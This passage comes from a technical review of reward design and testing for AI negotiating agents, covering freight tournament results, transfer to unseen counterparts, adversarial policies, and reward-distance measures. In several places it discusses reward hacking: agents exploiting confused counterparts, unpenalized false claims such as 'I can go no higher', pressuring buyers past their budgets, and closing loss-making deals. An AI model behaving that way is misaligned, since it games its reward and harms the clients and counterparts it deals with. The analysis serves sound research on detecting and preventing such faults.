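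The $255 figure is suspicious, however, because the rules limit a carrier's own offers to 7.5 percent above the reference price, or $225 on the most expensive route possible. Some shippers must therefore have offered more than the carrier could ask for. The rival-trained shipper is a likely source of these offers, because in a round the researchers traced, it opened at about 94 percent of its ceiling and its counterparts accepted at once. If so, the isolated carrier earned part of its income from another policy's mistake and would do worse in a market without that policy.

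As a shipper, the rival-trained policy did worse than all eight others in two of the three conditions. In the balanced market it averaged $788, while the others averaged between $1,039 and $1,125. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and deployment. One of the policy's inputs measures how well its other negotiations are going. In training it had only one negotiation, so this input stayed at a neutral value. In the tournament it had several, but the software kept the input neutral because the policy had not been trained on any other value. The policy therefore couldn't hold out for more in one negotiation when the others looked promising.

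This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The isolated policy also trained at a single table, yet it led the shippers in the balanced market. The paper rules out the reward as a cause because both policies' rewards include the same price score, but this reasoning leaves out the penalties, which work like the bonuses for agreement described earlier. Suppose a carrier that aims for a price score of v wins the job with probability 1 − v. With no penalty for losing, its best target is 0.5. A penalty of 0.15 lowers the target to 0.425, and a penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 0.25. Retraining the policy twice, once with a working input and once without the penalties, would show how much each contributed.

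The tournament has other limits. Its prices are synthetic, each program ran with a single group of settings, and the tests don't account for the relationship between prices on consecutive days. A signed-rank test also doesn't compare average earnings, so a carrier that earns nothing on most days and a lot on a few can lose the test to a carrier with the same average.

An extension added nine language models with no special training for this market. They lost 32 of 36 comparisons with OPT2 and ML2 and won none. One, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, got a job in only 2.5 percent of negotiations, mainly because it kept exceeding a 90-second time limit on the researchers' hardware.

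### Evidence that training carries over

Other trained negotiators have done better with unfamiliar counterparts. Liu and colleagues trained their cologne buyer against a single seller model, Qwen3. They then tested it against GPT-5.4 and against Qwen3 sellers whose prompts included a new paragraph telling them to beg, insult or refuse to budge. The table shows average rewards for the trained buyer and for GPT-5.4 as a buyer.

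| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, as in training | 0.766 | 0.402 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 0.182 |
| Qwen3, begging | 0.695 | 0.380 |
| Qwen3, insulting | 0.499 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3, unyielding | 0.117 | −0.001 |

Against the GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer's reward fell by almost half. The GPT-5.4 buyer's reward fell by slightly more, which suggests that this seller is harder for buyers in general and that the trained buyer kept most of its skill. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper reports 0.408 as both the trained buyer's average reward and its share of the surplus in completed deals. The two can't be equal if 25 percent of negotiations failed and scored zero. If the surplus share is correct, the average reward is about 0.31. The same correction gives the GPT-5.4 buyer about 0.17, so the trained buyer still has the higher reward.

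The hostile sellers are a weaker test of transfer because they use the same model the buyer trained against, with only the instructions changed. None of these comparisons shows how much a buyer could have earned by training against GPT-5.4. Training a second buyer that way and comparing the two buyers' earnings would show how much the first lost by training against a different seller.

Not every trained negotiator copes this well. The 8B seller of Bergemann and colleagues made more loss-making deals with an unfamiliar counterpart.

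In their multi-buyer study, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 seller to divide seven messages among three buyers, with at most three messages to each. The reward was the seller's profit as a fraction of the gap between its cost and the list price, capped at 1. The buyers were copies of the buyer from the earlier study, which were frozen after 60 updates. The three buyers came in random order, and there was always one with a low budget, one with a medium budget and one with a budget at or slightly above the list price.

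The test then changed several things at once. The seller had nine messages for five buyers, whose budgets could range from 40 to 115 percent of the list price. The buyers could also choose their own opening offers, which the simulator had previously kept low.

| Measure | Trained seller, original market | Trained seller, changed market | GPT-5.1, original market | GPT-5.1, changed market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
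| Reward | 0.580 | 0.540 | 0.123 | 0.400 |
| Deal rate | 82.8% | 70.7% | 68.0% | 95.1% |
| Profit fraction in deals | 0.700 | 0.770 | 0.181 | 0.421 |
| Deals made with the richest buyer | 99.5% | 70.7% | 38.2% | 46.5% |

The trained seller's reward fell only slightly in the changed market and was still the highest, but all 12 other models improved, including the untrained version of the same seller. The trained seller's lead over GPT-5.1 shrank from 0.457 to 0.140. This resembles the buyer that keeps offering $70 after sellers' costs fall, which maintains its score but misses the chance to buy for less.

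Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to the opening offers. The richest buyer now made the highest opening offer 63.7 percent of the time, so other models could find that buyer without much investigation. The budgets may matter too. In training, one buyer could always pay the list price, so a seller could safely hold out for a price near it. With the new budgets, about a third of negotiations have no such buyer. If the trained seller held out too long in those negotiations, that would explain why it closed fewer deals while GPT-5.1 closed more. Changing the budgets and the opening offers in separate tests would distinguish the two explanations.

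The buyers in the changed market were also less varied than they seem, because they came from three points in a single training run (after 50, 60 and 70 updates) and shared a base model, a reward and most of their training. The result is stronger evidence of transfer to new budgets and a larger market than of transfer to buyers that another company built.

### Simulated counterparts that can't make a bad deal

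In both studies, the simulator prevents counterparts from breaking their own limits. In the first, it intercepts any message in which the seller agrees to a price below its own cost. In the multi-buyer study, it discards any bid above a buyer's budget and has the buyer try again.

Without such a check, an agent could learn to exploit confused counterparts during training. Suppose the buyer's limit is $50, the seller's cost is $60, and a persistent buyer can get the seller to accept $40 one time in ten. Under the formula that Liu and colleagues use, that purchase scores (50 − 40) ÷ |50 − 60| = 1, the highest possible reward. Persisting would then average 0.1 and walking away would score zero, so the buyer would learn to stay in negotiations that have no gains from trade. With the check, persisting also scores zero, and the results are better evidence of bargaining skill because the buyer can't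 raise its score through sales below cost.

Real counterparts have no such protection, and even GPT-4.1 sometimes sold at a loss in the tests by Bergemann and colleagues. A trained buyer may get prices from such a seller that the seller's company later disputes. The multi-buyer seller could cause more harm. It learned to repeat the list price until buyers raised their bids, while the simulator kept them within budget. A less disciplined buyer might exceed its budget under that pressure, which would raise the seller's reward. A developer could keep the check during training and turn it off in a separate test to measure how often the agent's tactics push counterparts past their limits.

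### Habits that only training partners share

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. This has worked very well in chess, Go and poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In a negotiation, both sides also lose if they fail to agree, so each has to anticipate what the other will accept. Suppose the agents settle on $65 for the bicycle in one training run and $90 in another. In both runs, buyer and seller always agree and divide the full $40 surplus. But the first run's buyer won't go above $65 and the second run's seller won't go below $90, so they never agree when paired. The second run's buyer and the first run's seller do agree, because the buyer will pay $90 and the seller will accept $65. On average, mixed pairs lose half the surplus.

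Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of this loss called joint-policy correlation. A developer repeats the training several times, pairs agents from different runs, and compares their scores with those of agents that trained together. In one laser tag game, agents from different runs scored 34.2 percent lower. Two other tasks showed little or no loss, so the problem depends on how closely the players have to coordinate.

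Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9, and both players earn a lever's value if they choose the same one. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1, but agents from separate training runs usually settle on different levers. An agent paired with a stranger would earn only 0.11 on average by choosing at random among the nine, so its best choice is the 0.9 lever, which self-play would never select.

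Their Other-Play method finds that lever by training an agent with a partner that sees the interchangeable options in a shuffled order. The pair can't agree on "the third lever" because each sees the levers in a different order. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with independently trained partners. Self-play agents in Hanabi invent private signals. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a hint of "blue" that tells the partner to play the leftmost card.

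Other-Play is hard to apply to bargaining. It needs a list of the game's interchangeable options, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding these options is computationally hard. Hu and colleagues also define Other-Play for games in which both players receive the same reward, whereas a buyer and a seller want different prices. But private habits still arise between agents with different interests, as they did with the pricing programs that coordinated poorly with new partners and the negotiators whose language drifted away from English.

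### Counterparts that search for weaknesses

A policy that does well with every ordinary counterpart can still lose to one trained specifically to beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an opponent for KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo into positions where the program blundered, though it didn't play Go well in general. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tried three defences: training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

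Exploiting a negotiator may take less effort. Suppose a buyer opens at $60 and adds $5 after each refusal until it reaches its $100 limit. This works well with sellers that accept the first offer above their cost. A seller that has noticed the pattern refuses until the buyer offers $100. If the sellers in training don't learn, the reward never penalizes the buyer for being predictable. After deployment, a large retailer might negotiate with thousands of copies of the same agent, which would give it many chances to find the pattern.

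Two programs in the freight tournament include a defence against this. OPT shifts each offer by a small random amount, and OPT2 chooses at random among offers whose expected value is within 5 percent of the best. The tournament kept every program fixed, so no counterpart tried to learn these patterns, and the value of the defence is unknown. The hostile sellers that the cologne buyer faced were also scripted to be rude or stubborn, and none adapted to the buyer's habits.

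### Training against varied populations

The usual remedy is to train against many kinds of counterpart. Lanctot and colleagues build such a population automatically:

1. Start with a policy that acts at random for each player.
2. Train a new policy for each player against a mixture of the other side's existing policies.
3. Add the new policies to the population.
4. Play the policies against one another, use the results to adjust the mixture, and repeat.

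Every policy keeps at least a small share of the mixture, so new policies still train against the older ones. A faster version of the method, which trains several levels of policies in parallel, cut the loss between separately trained laser tag players from 34.2 to 5.5 percent.

Training against varied counterparts reduces what an agent gains from each type if it can't tell them apart. Suppose half the sellers have costs from $40 to $80 and half from $70 to $110. A buyer that makes everyone the same offer does best by offering $77.50. It gains an average of $21.09 from the first group and $4.22 from the second, about $1.41 less from each than a buyer that knew which group it faced. That loss is small compared with the risk of offering everyone $70, which would gain nothing from the second group. A buyer that could infer the group from a seller's opening price might avoid the loss.

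Training against more complicated counterparts can reduce performance much more. In *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025), an agent trained with PPO did well against four simple negotiating programs, even in randomly generated negotiations it had never seen. When training also included programs from a 2022 negotiation competition, the agent did much worse against every opponent, including the original four.

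Renting suggests that the agent couldn't learn what kind of opponent it faced, because it saw only the latest offers and how often each side had proposed each option. Many competition programs also refuse to concede until close to the deadline, so an agent has to make a long series of seemingly pointless offers before it finds out whether holding firm works. Another possible reason is that the agent had too little practice. Both versions trained for two million steps, so the one with 18 opponents instead of four spent, on average, less than a quarter as many steps on each. Training for longer, with and without a full record of the opponent's offers, would show whether the agent lacked practice or information.

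The counterparts in training also have to vary in the ways that matter after deployment. The isolated freight policy trained against five kinds of counterpart, including rule-based, search and optimizing programs. Its match rate still collapsed because it had never competed with another carrier for the same job. Varying the number of rival carriers might have helped, but adding a sixth kind of shipper probably wouldn't have.

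## Comparing a reward with intended outcomes before training

Training against more kinds of counterpart can't correct a reward that ranks outcomes in the wrong order. A developer can look for this fault before training, using only a list of outcomes and some arithmetic.

Suppose the buyer with the $100 limit may meet a seller whose cost is $60, so that a worthwhile deal is possible, or one whose cost is $105, so that none is. The table lists five outcomes from best to worst for the client. Walking away from the $60 seller ranks below walking away from the $105 seller because the buyer misses a worthwhile deal. The floored reward is the buyer's gain in dollars with losses counted as zero, and the signed reward keeps losses negative. The threshold reward is the one from *The Art of Saying No*, applied to the $40 surplus.

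| Outcome, best first | Floored | Signed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $65 | 35 | 35 | 0.875 |
| Deal at $95 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Walks away from the $105 seller | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walks away from the $60 seller | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deal at $110 | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |

The five outcomes form ten pairs. The signed reward orders nine correctly and ties the tenth, which is the pair of walk-aways. The floored reward orders seven correctly and ties three. The threshold reward orders six correctly, ties two and reverses two, because it scores both walk-aways above the $95 deal. The client's outside option determines whether those reversals are faults, so the client has to state it before ranking the outcomes.

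A $5 bonus for agreement would turn two of the floored reward's ties into reversals. With the same bonus, the signed reward gives scores of 40, 10, 0, 0 and −5, which are in the same order as before. The bonus still creates a fault, but the list doesn't show it because it has no price between $100 and $105. A deal at $103, for example, would score 2, while walking away would score 0. The most useful outcomes to list are therefore those just on either side of each limit.

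When a reward depends on only a few numbers, a program can check it almost completely. For example, if price, limit and cost are whole-dollar amounts up to $200, there are eight million combinations, and a computer can score them all quickly. The program can then list every case in which a loss scores at least as high as walking away.

### Sanity checks from self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks of this kind in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and applied them to rewards from 19 publications. In one check, they compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine rewards with enough detail for the comparison, seven scored the crash higher.

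Even a reward that ranks single outcomes correctly can tolerate too much risk. To test this, Knox and colleagues look for the point at which a reward is indifferent between a safe outcome and a gamble:

score of safe outcome = p × score of success + (1 − p) × score of failure

For the cars, they converted p into the distance driven per collision. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as they roughly estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers over the same distance. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

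The same calculation works for the bicycle buyer. Consider a policy that buys at $65 with probability p and at $110 otherwise. Under the signed reward, its average score equals that of walking away when 35p = 10(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.22. The policy therefore scores higher than walking away even if it breaks the client's limit in three-quarters of its purchases. If the client would accept at most one violation in 20 purchases, the $110 deal has to score −665.

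A penalty that large could stop the agent from learning to buy at all. Liu and colleagues' untrained buyer made over-budget offers about 10 percent of the time. If a bicycle buyer bought at $110 that often and at $65 otherwise, its average reward would be −35, and it would learn to walk away from every seller. Knox and colleagues discuss the same objection for cars. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Roy proposes constrained optimization as a more direct way to specify behaviour. With this method, the designer sets an acceptable violation rate and training adjusts the penalty to meet it.

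Here is how the eight checks might apply to a buying agent:

| Check | Possible fault in the buyer's reward |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Points for low opening offers, even when they lose good deals |
| Wrong preference order | A loss scores as high as walking away |
| Wrong risk tolerance | A few bargains outweigh many purchases over the limit |
| Learnable loophole | A higher score for choosing sellers with inflated asking prices |
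| Missing outcome | No cost for false claims |
| Redundant outcomes | Surplus share and discount both reward the same price cut |
| Trial-and-error design | The developer adjusts weights until one agent behaves well |
| Incomplete description | No stated score for running out of time |

Failing any of the first four checks means the reward has a problem, while failing any of the others is a warning. All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error, which can overfit a reward to one training setup.

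Knox and colleagues suggest looking for loopholes by taking an example of bad behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the rewards for the two versions. For the cologne buyer, a developer could delete "I can go no higher" from the transcript and keep the $30 price. The reward would stay at 0.79, which shows that it does not penalize dishonesty.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating rewards. It also described checking by hand whether a driving reward encourages undesired behaviour as impractical. The same is true when a judge scores whole conversations, because nobody can list every possible conversation.

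### Measuring agreement with a ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the count of correct, tied and reversed pairs into a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

coefficient = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X counts pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y counts pairs tied only in the person's. The coefficient ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for complete agreement. For the bicycle outcomes, it is 0.95 for the signed reward, 0.84 for the floored reward and 0.45 for the threshold reward. If the client considers the two walk-aways equally good, the coefficient for the signed reward is 1.

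The method also works for gambles. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful drive scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50, which puts the three outcomes in the right order. But a car that succeeds 90 percent of the time and crashes otherwise averages 4, so it scores higher than a parked car, although a person would probably prefer the parked car. With this gamble on the list, one of the six pairs is reversed and the coefficient falls to 0.67.

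The coefficient counts every pair equally, so ranking a $65 deal and a $66 deal incorrectly lowers it as much as ranking a $65 deal and a $500 deal incorrectly. It also depends on which outcomes the developer lists. The signed reward scores 0.95 with or without the $5 bonus, so a high coefficient is not enough to approve a reward.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners saw a ranking of 12 examples of an agent looking for food and water on a small grid, then chose between pairs of reward functions. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65 percent of the time. Seeing the coefficient raised this to 93 percent, and adding a chart of the rankings raised it to 95 percent. Their mental workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale.

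The improvement is large, but the test favoured the coefficient because the "expert" ranking came from the same task score that determined which agent was better. The study shows that the coefficient helps people match a known goal, but it is weaker evidence that the coefficient would help when a client's preferences are inconsistent or hard to express. Three participants also chose correctly every time without the coefficient.

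*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used a harder task. Practitioners used a human expert's preferences between video clips to set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the six rewards designed with the coefficient landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the five designed without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants with the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

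To avoid this work, the follow-up also trains a reward model to agree with people's choices. Its method, Soft-TAC, replaces the count of correct pairs with a smooth function that an algorithm can optimize. Each pair has a limited effect, so one mislabelled comparison can't dominate the result. In the limit where the function becomes a strict count, mistaken labels don't change which reward is best, as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong. However, in that limit, all rewards that order every labelled pair correctly are equally good. If the comparisons include no price between $100 and $105, they give Soft-TAC no basis for rejecting the $5 bonus.

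The two studies used a grid world, a spacecraft, simulated robots and a racing game, so they don't show how well the coefficient works for negotiation or finance. Muslimani and colleagues note that most reward design tools, including some newer ones that use language models, need slow training runs. A language model could also suggest outcomes for a developer's list, but the developer should still run the reward code on each suggestion because the model may misread the code.

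### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Developers often add points to a reward to make learning faster, which researchers call reward shaping. Of the 19 driving publications, 13 did this, for example by rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane. The extra points can change which policy is best, but Ng, Harada and Russell identified a kind in 1999 that doesn't. The developer gives every situation a number, called its potential, and adds

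γ × potential of next situation − potential of current situation

to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 1, each potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once. The total is then the final potential minus the starting one. The agent can't change the starting potential, so the added points don't affect its choices if every ending has the same potential.

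Suppose a developer rewards the bicycle buyer for narrowing the gap between the two sides' offers by setting the potential to minus the gap. The seller asks $120 and the buyer offers $60, so the potential starts at −60. When the gap narrows to $30, the buyer earns 30 points. If they then agree, the gap closes and the buyer earns another 30. If the buyer instead walks away and the potential stays at −30, the buyer earns nothing more, so agreement effectively gets a 30-point bonus. To avoid this, the developer has to set the potential to zero at every ending. Walking away then also earns 30 points, and the added reward totals 60 either way.

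A bonus for agreement is harmful for the same reason. It acts like a potential of 5 for a deal and 0 for no deal, so the potential at the end of the negotiation depends on the outcome. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) restates the 1999 result for tasks that never end, where γ is below 1. In such a task, an agent that entered the "deal" state would stay in it, and the shaping rule would subtract a small amount at every later step until the whole bonus was gone. A negotiation ends at the deal, so the agent keeps the bonus.

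Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to several agents in 2011. The potentials cancel for each agent whatever the others do, so shaping doesn't change an agent's best response to the others or the set of possible equilibria. But it does affect what the agents try during training, so it can change which equilibrium they reach. For example, a buyer and seller that would have settled on $65 might settle on $90 instead.

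Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number or adding the same number to each negotiation's total is also harmless. Adding a number to every round is not, because a bonus per round encourages the agent to keep talking and a penalty encourages it to finish sooner.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the coefficient unchanged only when the compared outcomes share the same starting conditions. The two walk-aways in the list of five outcomes start with different sellers, so shaping could rank either one higher without changing the best policy. The signed reward ranks them equally, which is harmless because the agent never chooses between them. A developer should compare outcomes that the agent could reach from the same starting point.

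### Distances between reward functions

People usually evaluate a reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. Gleave and colleagues show that a bad reward can pass this test. Suppose the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent chooses A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unavailable, it chooses C over B. A bicycle-buying agent trained only with $60 sellers could have the same problem. Its reward might score a $110 deal above walking away, and nobody would notice until the agent met a $105 seller.

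Gleave and colleagues propose comparing rewards directly with a distance called EPIC. It first removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each step's reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation, and the capital letters are random draws. The terms in brackets cancel any shaping in the reward. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps. Using correlation removes differences in scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2), which is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation.

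For the five bicycle outcomes, with the signed reward as the reference, this last calculation alone gives a distance of 0.24 for the threshold reward, 0.13 for the floored reward and 0.07 for the signed reward with a $5 bonus. The distance detects the bonus that the ranking missed, but such a small value gives little indication that the buyer will now pay up to $105. Including more prices between $100 and $105 would change the distance, so the result again depends on which cases the developer chooses.

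EPIC comes with a guarantee. If an agent is optimal for one reward, its loss according to the other is at most

16 × K × typical size of the reference reward × distance ÷ (1 − γ)

K is at least 1 and grows when the chosen steps poorly represent what the agents do. The guarantee is loose. If every step's reward has the same size, positive or negative, no policy can lose more than 2 × size ÷ (1 − γ), so the formula is useful only when the distance is below 0.125, or below a smaller value if K is above 1.

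EPIC also evaluates steps that could never happen. A learned reward model for negotiation might have to score a jump from an opening offer for a bicycle to a signed contract for a car. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) shows that unreliable scores for impossible steps can make EPIC ineffective. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose more realistic steps. For a negotiator, this requires a model of how counterparts reply, which is especially hard to know before deployment.

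*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a third family of distances, which are unaffected by differences in shaping, in scale, and in how a reward is spread across the possible results of an action. Suppose a seller accepts a $70 offer half the time. One reward gives the $100 buyer 30 points if the seller accepts and 0 if the seller refuses, and another gives it 15 points for the offer whether or not the seller accepts. Both average 15 points, so they rank policies the same way as long as the chance of acceptance stays the same.

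| Distance | Differences it ignores | What it needs | Guarantee | Correlation with loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping and scale | A broad set of steps | Upper limit on loss for optimal policies | 0.778 |
| DARD | Shaping and scale | A model of the environment | None proved | 0.782 |
| STARC | Shaping, scale and spread across results | Samples from the environment | Upper and lower limits on worst-case loss | 0.856 |

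The correlations come from 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, where the loss is what an agent gives up by optimizing the wrong reward. STARC also has the strongest theory, since its distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank every policy in the same order. Its estimates can still be far off in larger tasks. With a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy was about 0.90, although the true distance is zero. The estimate for an opposite reward was 1.71, so the method correctly ranked the shaped copy as closer, but it would be hard to set a pass mark using these estimates.

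A STARC distance also applies only to the environment used to calculate it. If a simulator blocks every purchase over the buyer's limit, the floored and signed rewards never differ, so the distance between them is zero. The distance becomes positive once the agent can overspend. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues leave settings with several learning agents to future work, so their guarantees don't cover a counterpart that adapts.

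The main obstacle to using these distances for a negotiator is finding a correct reward to compare against. All three distances compare one reward with another, and a developer who had a reward that matched the client's wishes could train on it. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards built by different methods and giving more credence to large clusters of similar rewards. But several of the negotiation rewards described earlier give zero for walking away, whatever the outside option is worth, so they could cluster together and share the same mistake.

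Distances are more useful when the developer trusts a reward that is too expensive to use in training. For example, a panel of people might score a few hundred negotiations, and the developer could compare a cheaper automated judge with the panel. Such a sample covers few of the possible steps in a conversation. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses this problem.

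### Why certification is so difficult

Ideally, a certificate would show that a reward is unhackable, meaning that raising the written reward can never reduce the intended one. A 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows that almost no useful reward meets this standard once the agent can act partly at random. For example, the floored reward reverses none of the ten pairs of bicycle outcomes, but it can reverse the ranking between a policy that always buys at $95 and one that buys at $65 with probability p and at $110 otherwise.

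- The floored reward prefers the gamble when 35p > 5, or p above 14.3 percent.
- The signed reward prefers it when 35p − 10(1 − p) > 5, or p above 33.3 percent.

Between those probabilities, the two rewards rank the two policies in opposite order. At 20 percent, the gamble averages 7 under the floored reward but loses the client $1 on average, while the steady policy gains $5. Skalse and colleagues use the same idea in part of their proof, where they mix the best and worst policies in different proportions and show that any difference between the two rewards' break-even points reverses the ranking of some pair of policies.

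The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. A finite list of policies can avoid it. For example, the floored reward would be unhackable if the buyer could choose only among five policies, each of which always produced one of the five outcomes. But a language model that picks its words by probability has far more policies available during training.

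The definition counts a reversal even if the agent would never find the policies involved or the client would lose only a cent. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals below a chosen size. With the outcomes above, preferring the gamble to the $95 purchase loses the client at most about $8.57, so a $10 tolerance would ignore the reversal. If the bad purchase cost $500 instead of $110, the loss could reach about $343. The tolerance therefore provides little protection unless the developer has included the worst possible outcomes.

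Laidlaw and colleagues compare the trained policy with a base policy. This is closer to what a client cares about, but a developer usually has to train an agent first. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Instead of trying to certify a reward, a developer can build an agent that expects it to be incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. A common way to express this is

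probability of choosing a reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

where β measures how carefully the designer chooses. The agent uses this formula to work out which intentions could have led to the written reward. It then avoids situations where those intentions disagree about what is good.

Suppose a developer wrote the floored reward for the bicycle buyer, and two explanations are equally likely. Either $100 is a firm limit and a $110 purchase is worth −$10, or the client badly needs a bicycle and a $110 purchase is worth $5. If the buyer trained only with $60 sellers, it never needed to pay more than $100, so the written reward fits both explanations equally well. A $110 purchase is then worth −$2.50 on average, so the buyer walks away, whereas the floored reward alone would have left it indifferent between buying and walking away.

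The result reverses if the training environment included no-gains sellers but the developer never checked what happened with them. Suppose 35 percent of sellers asked $110, and an agent trained on the floored reward bought from them half the time because buying and not buying scored the same. If the limit were firm, a careful developer would have noticed these losses and chosen the signed reward, so the agent treats the floored reward as evidence that the client will pay more. With β at 1 per dollar and only these two rewards to choose from, the probability of a firm limit drops from 50 to 17 percent. A $110 purchase then appears to be worth $2.40, and the agent overspends.

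*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) differs on this assumption about careful designers. It also treats the true reward as unknown and the written one as an approximation, but assumes that the approximation doesn't depend on the environment once the true reward is fixed. Under that assumption, the choice of training sellers would not change what the buyer could learn from the written reward.

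*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's task easier by letting them write a separate reward for each environment and then inferring one true reward that explains them all. A developer could write one reward for worthwhile deals, another for no-gains scenarios and another for buyers with a second offer. The developer then considers each case separately, but the method still assumes that they choose a reasonably good reward for each one.

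*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that inverse reward design reduced reward hacking in experiments and made agents more cautious in new situations. It also describes asking the user about situations where the agent is uncertain. A buying agent, for example, could check with the client before paying $110. An agent that is cautious but doesn't ask could miss good deals, because almost every counterpart is new in some way.

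The agent also cannot consider intentions that the developer did not include as possibilities. If every candidate reward depends only on price, the buyer may become uncertain about how much the client will pay, but it will never infer that the client wants it to be honest.

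## Testing the trained policy before deployment

Checking a reward before training shows which outcomes score highest, but not what an agent will learn to do. In one negotiation from the multi-buyer study by Liu and colleagues, an untrained seller with a cost of $18.75 sold to the buyer with the middle budget for $19.00. It earned 0.015 out of 1, a reasonable score for a 25-cent profit. The fault appears only in the transcript, where the seller reasoned privately that $19.00 exceeded its cost and so secured an immediate reward, and never negotiated with the buyer whose budget was $40.11.

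Even when the reward ranks every outcome correctly, a policy can stop improving too early or come to rely on a habit of its training partners. To find these faults, a developer has to freeze the trained policy and run it in conditions that were not part of its training.

### A test sequence for a negotiator

The developer should test the exact version that clients will use, with the same prompt, tools and randomness, and score it on the intended outcome. The training reward may not be a suitable measure of that outcome. For example, a test should count the losses that Bergemann and colleagues scored at zero in training.

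| Test | What the developer changes | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| No possible gain | Puts the seller's cost above the buyer's limit | Deal-closing bias |
| Price levels | Shifts or multiplies all the prices | Memorized prices and offers too close to a threshold |
| Unseen counterparts | Brings in other companies' models, and people | Habits that only the training partners share |
| Hostile counterparts | Trains an opponent against the frozen policy | Predictable concessions |
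| Scarce markets | Adds rivals for the same deal | Holding out until a rival takes the deal |
| Measures outside the reward | Rescores the logs of the other tests | Reward hacking, such as false claims that lower the price |

An agent that always walks away will pass any test in which no deal could benefit both sides. To catch this, the developer can pair each such scenario with a nearly identical one in which a deal is possible. If the buyer's limit is $100, the seller's cost might be $101 in one scenario and $95 in the other, with the same opening messages. The buyer can't see the seller's cost, so it has to learn from the bargaining whether a deal is possible. A third version could introduce a second seller at $80 halfway through, to test whether the buyer stops accepting higher prices from the first.

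Multiplying every dollar amount by ten tests whether the policy depends on particular price levels. A buyer that paid $75 with a limit of $100 should pay about $750 with a limit of $1,000, because the bargaining problem is otherwise the same. If it pays $950, its behavior probably depends on particular dollar amounts. The goods must be plausible at both prices, since a language model has already learned roughly what a used bicycle costs. Shifting the seller's cost by $1 or $5 shows how close the buyer's offers are to the point where the deal fails.

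Testing against unseen counterparts requires opponents the policy did not train with, not a training partner given a rude prompt. For the hostile test, the developer can train an opponent against the frozen policy and reward it for its own gain. How many negotiations the opponent needs to find a weakness matters as much as whether it finds one. A weakness that takes 50 attempts to find is a practical danger to a client, but one that takes five million may not be.

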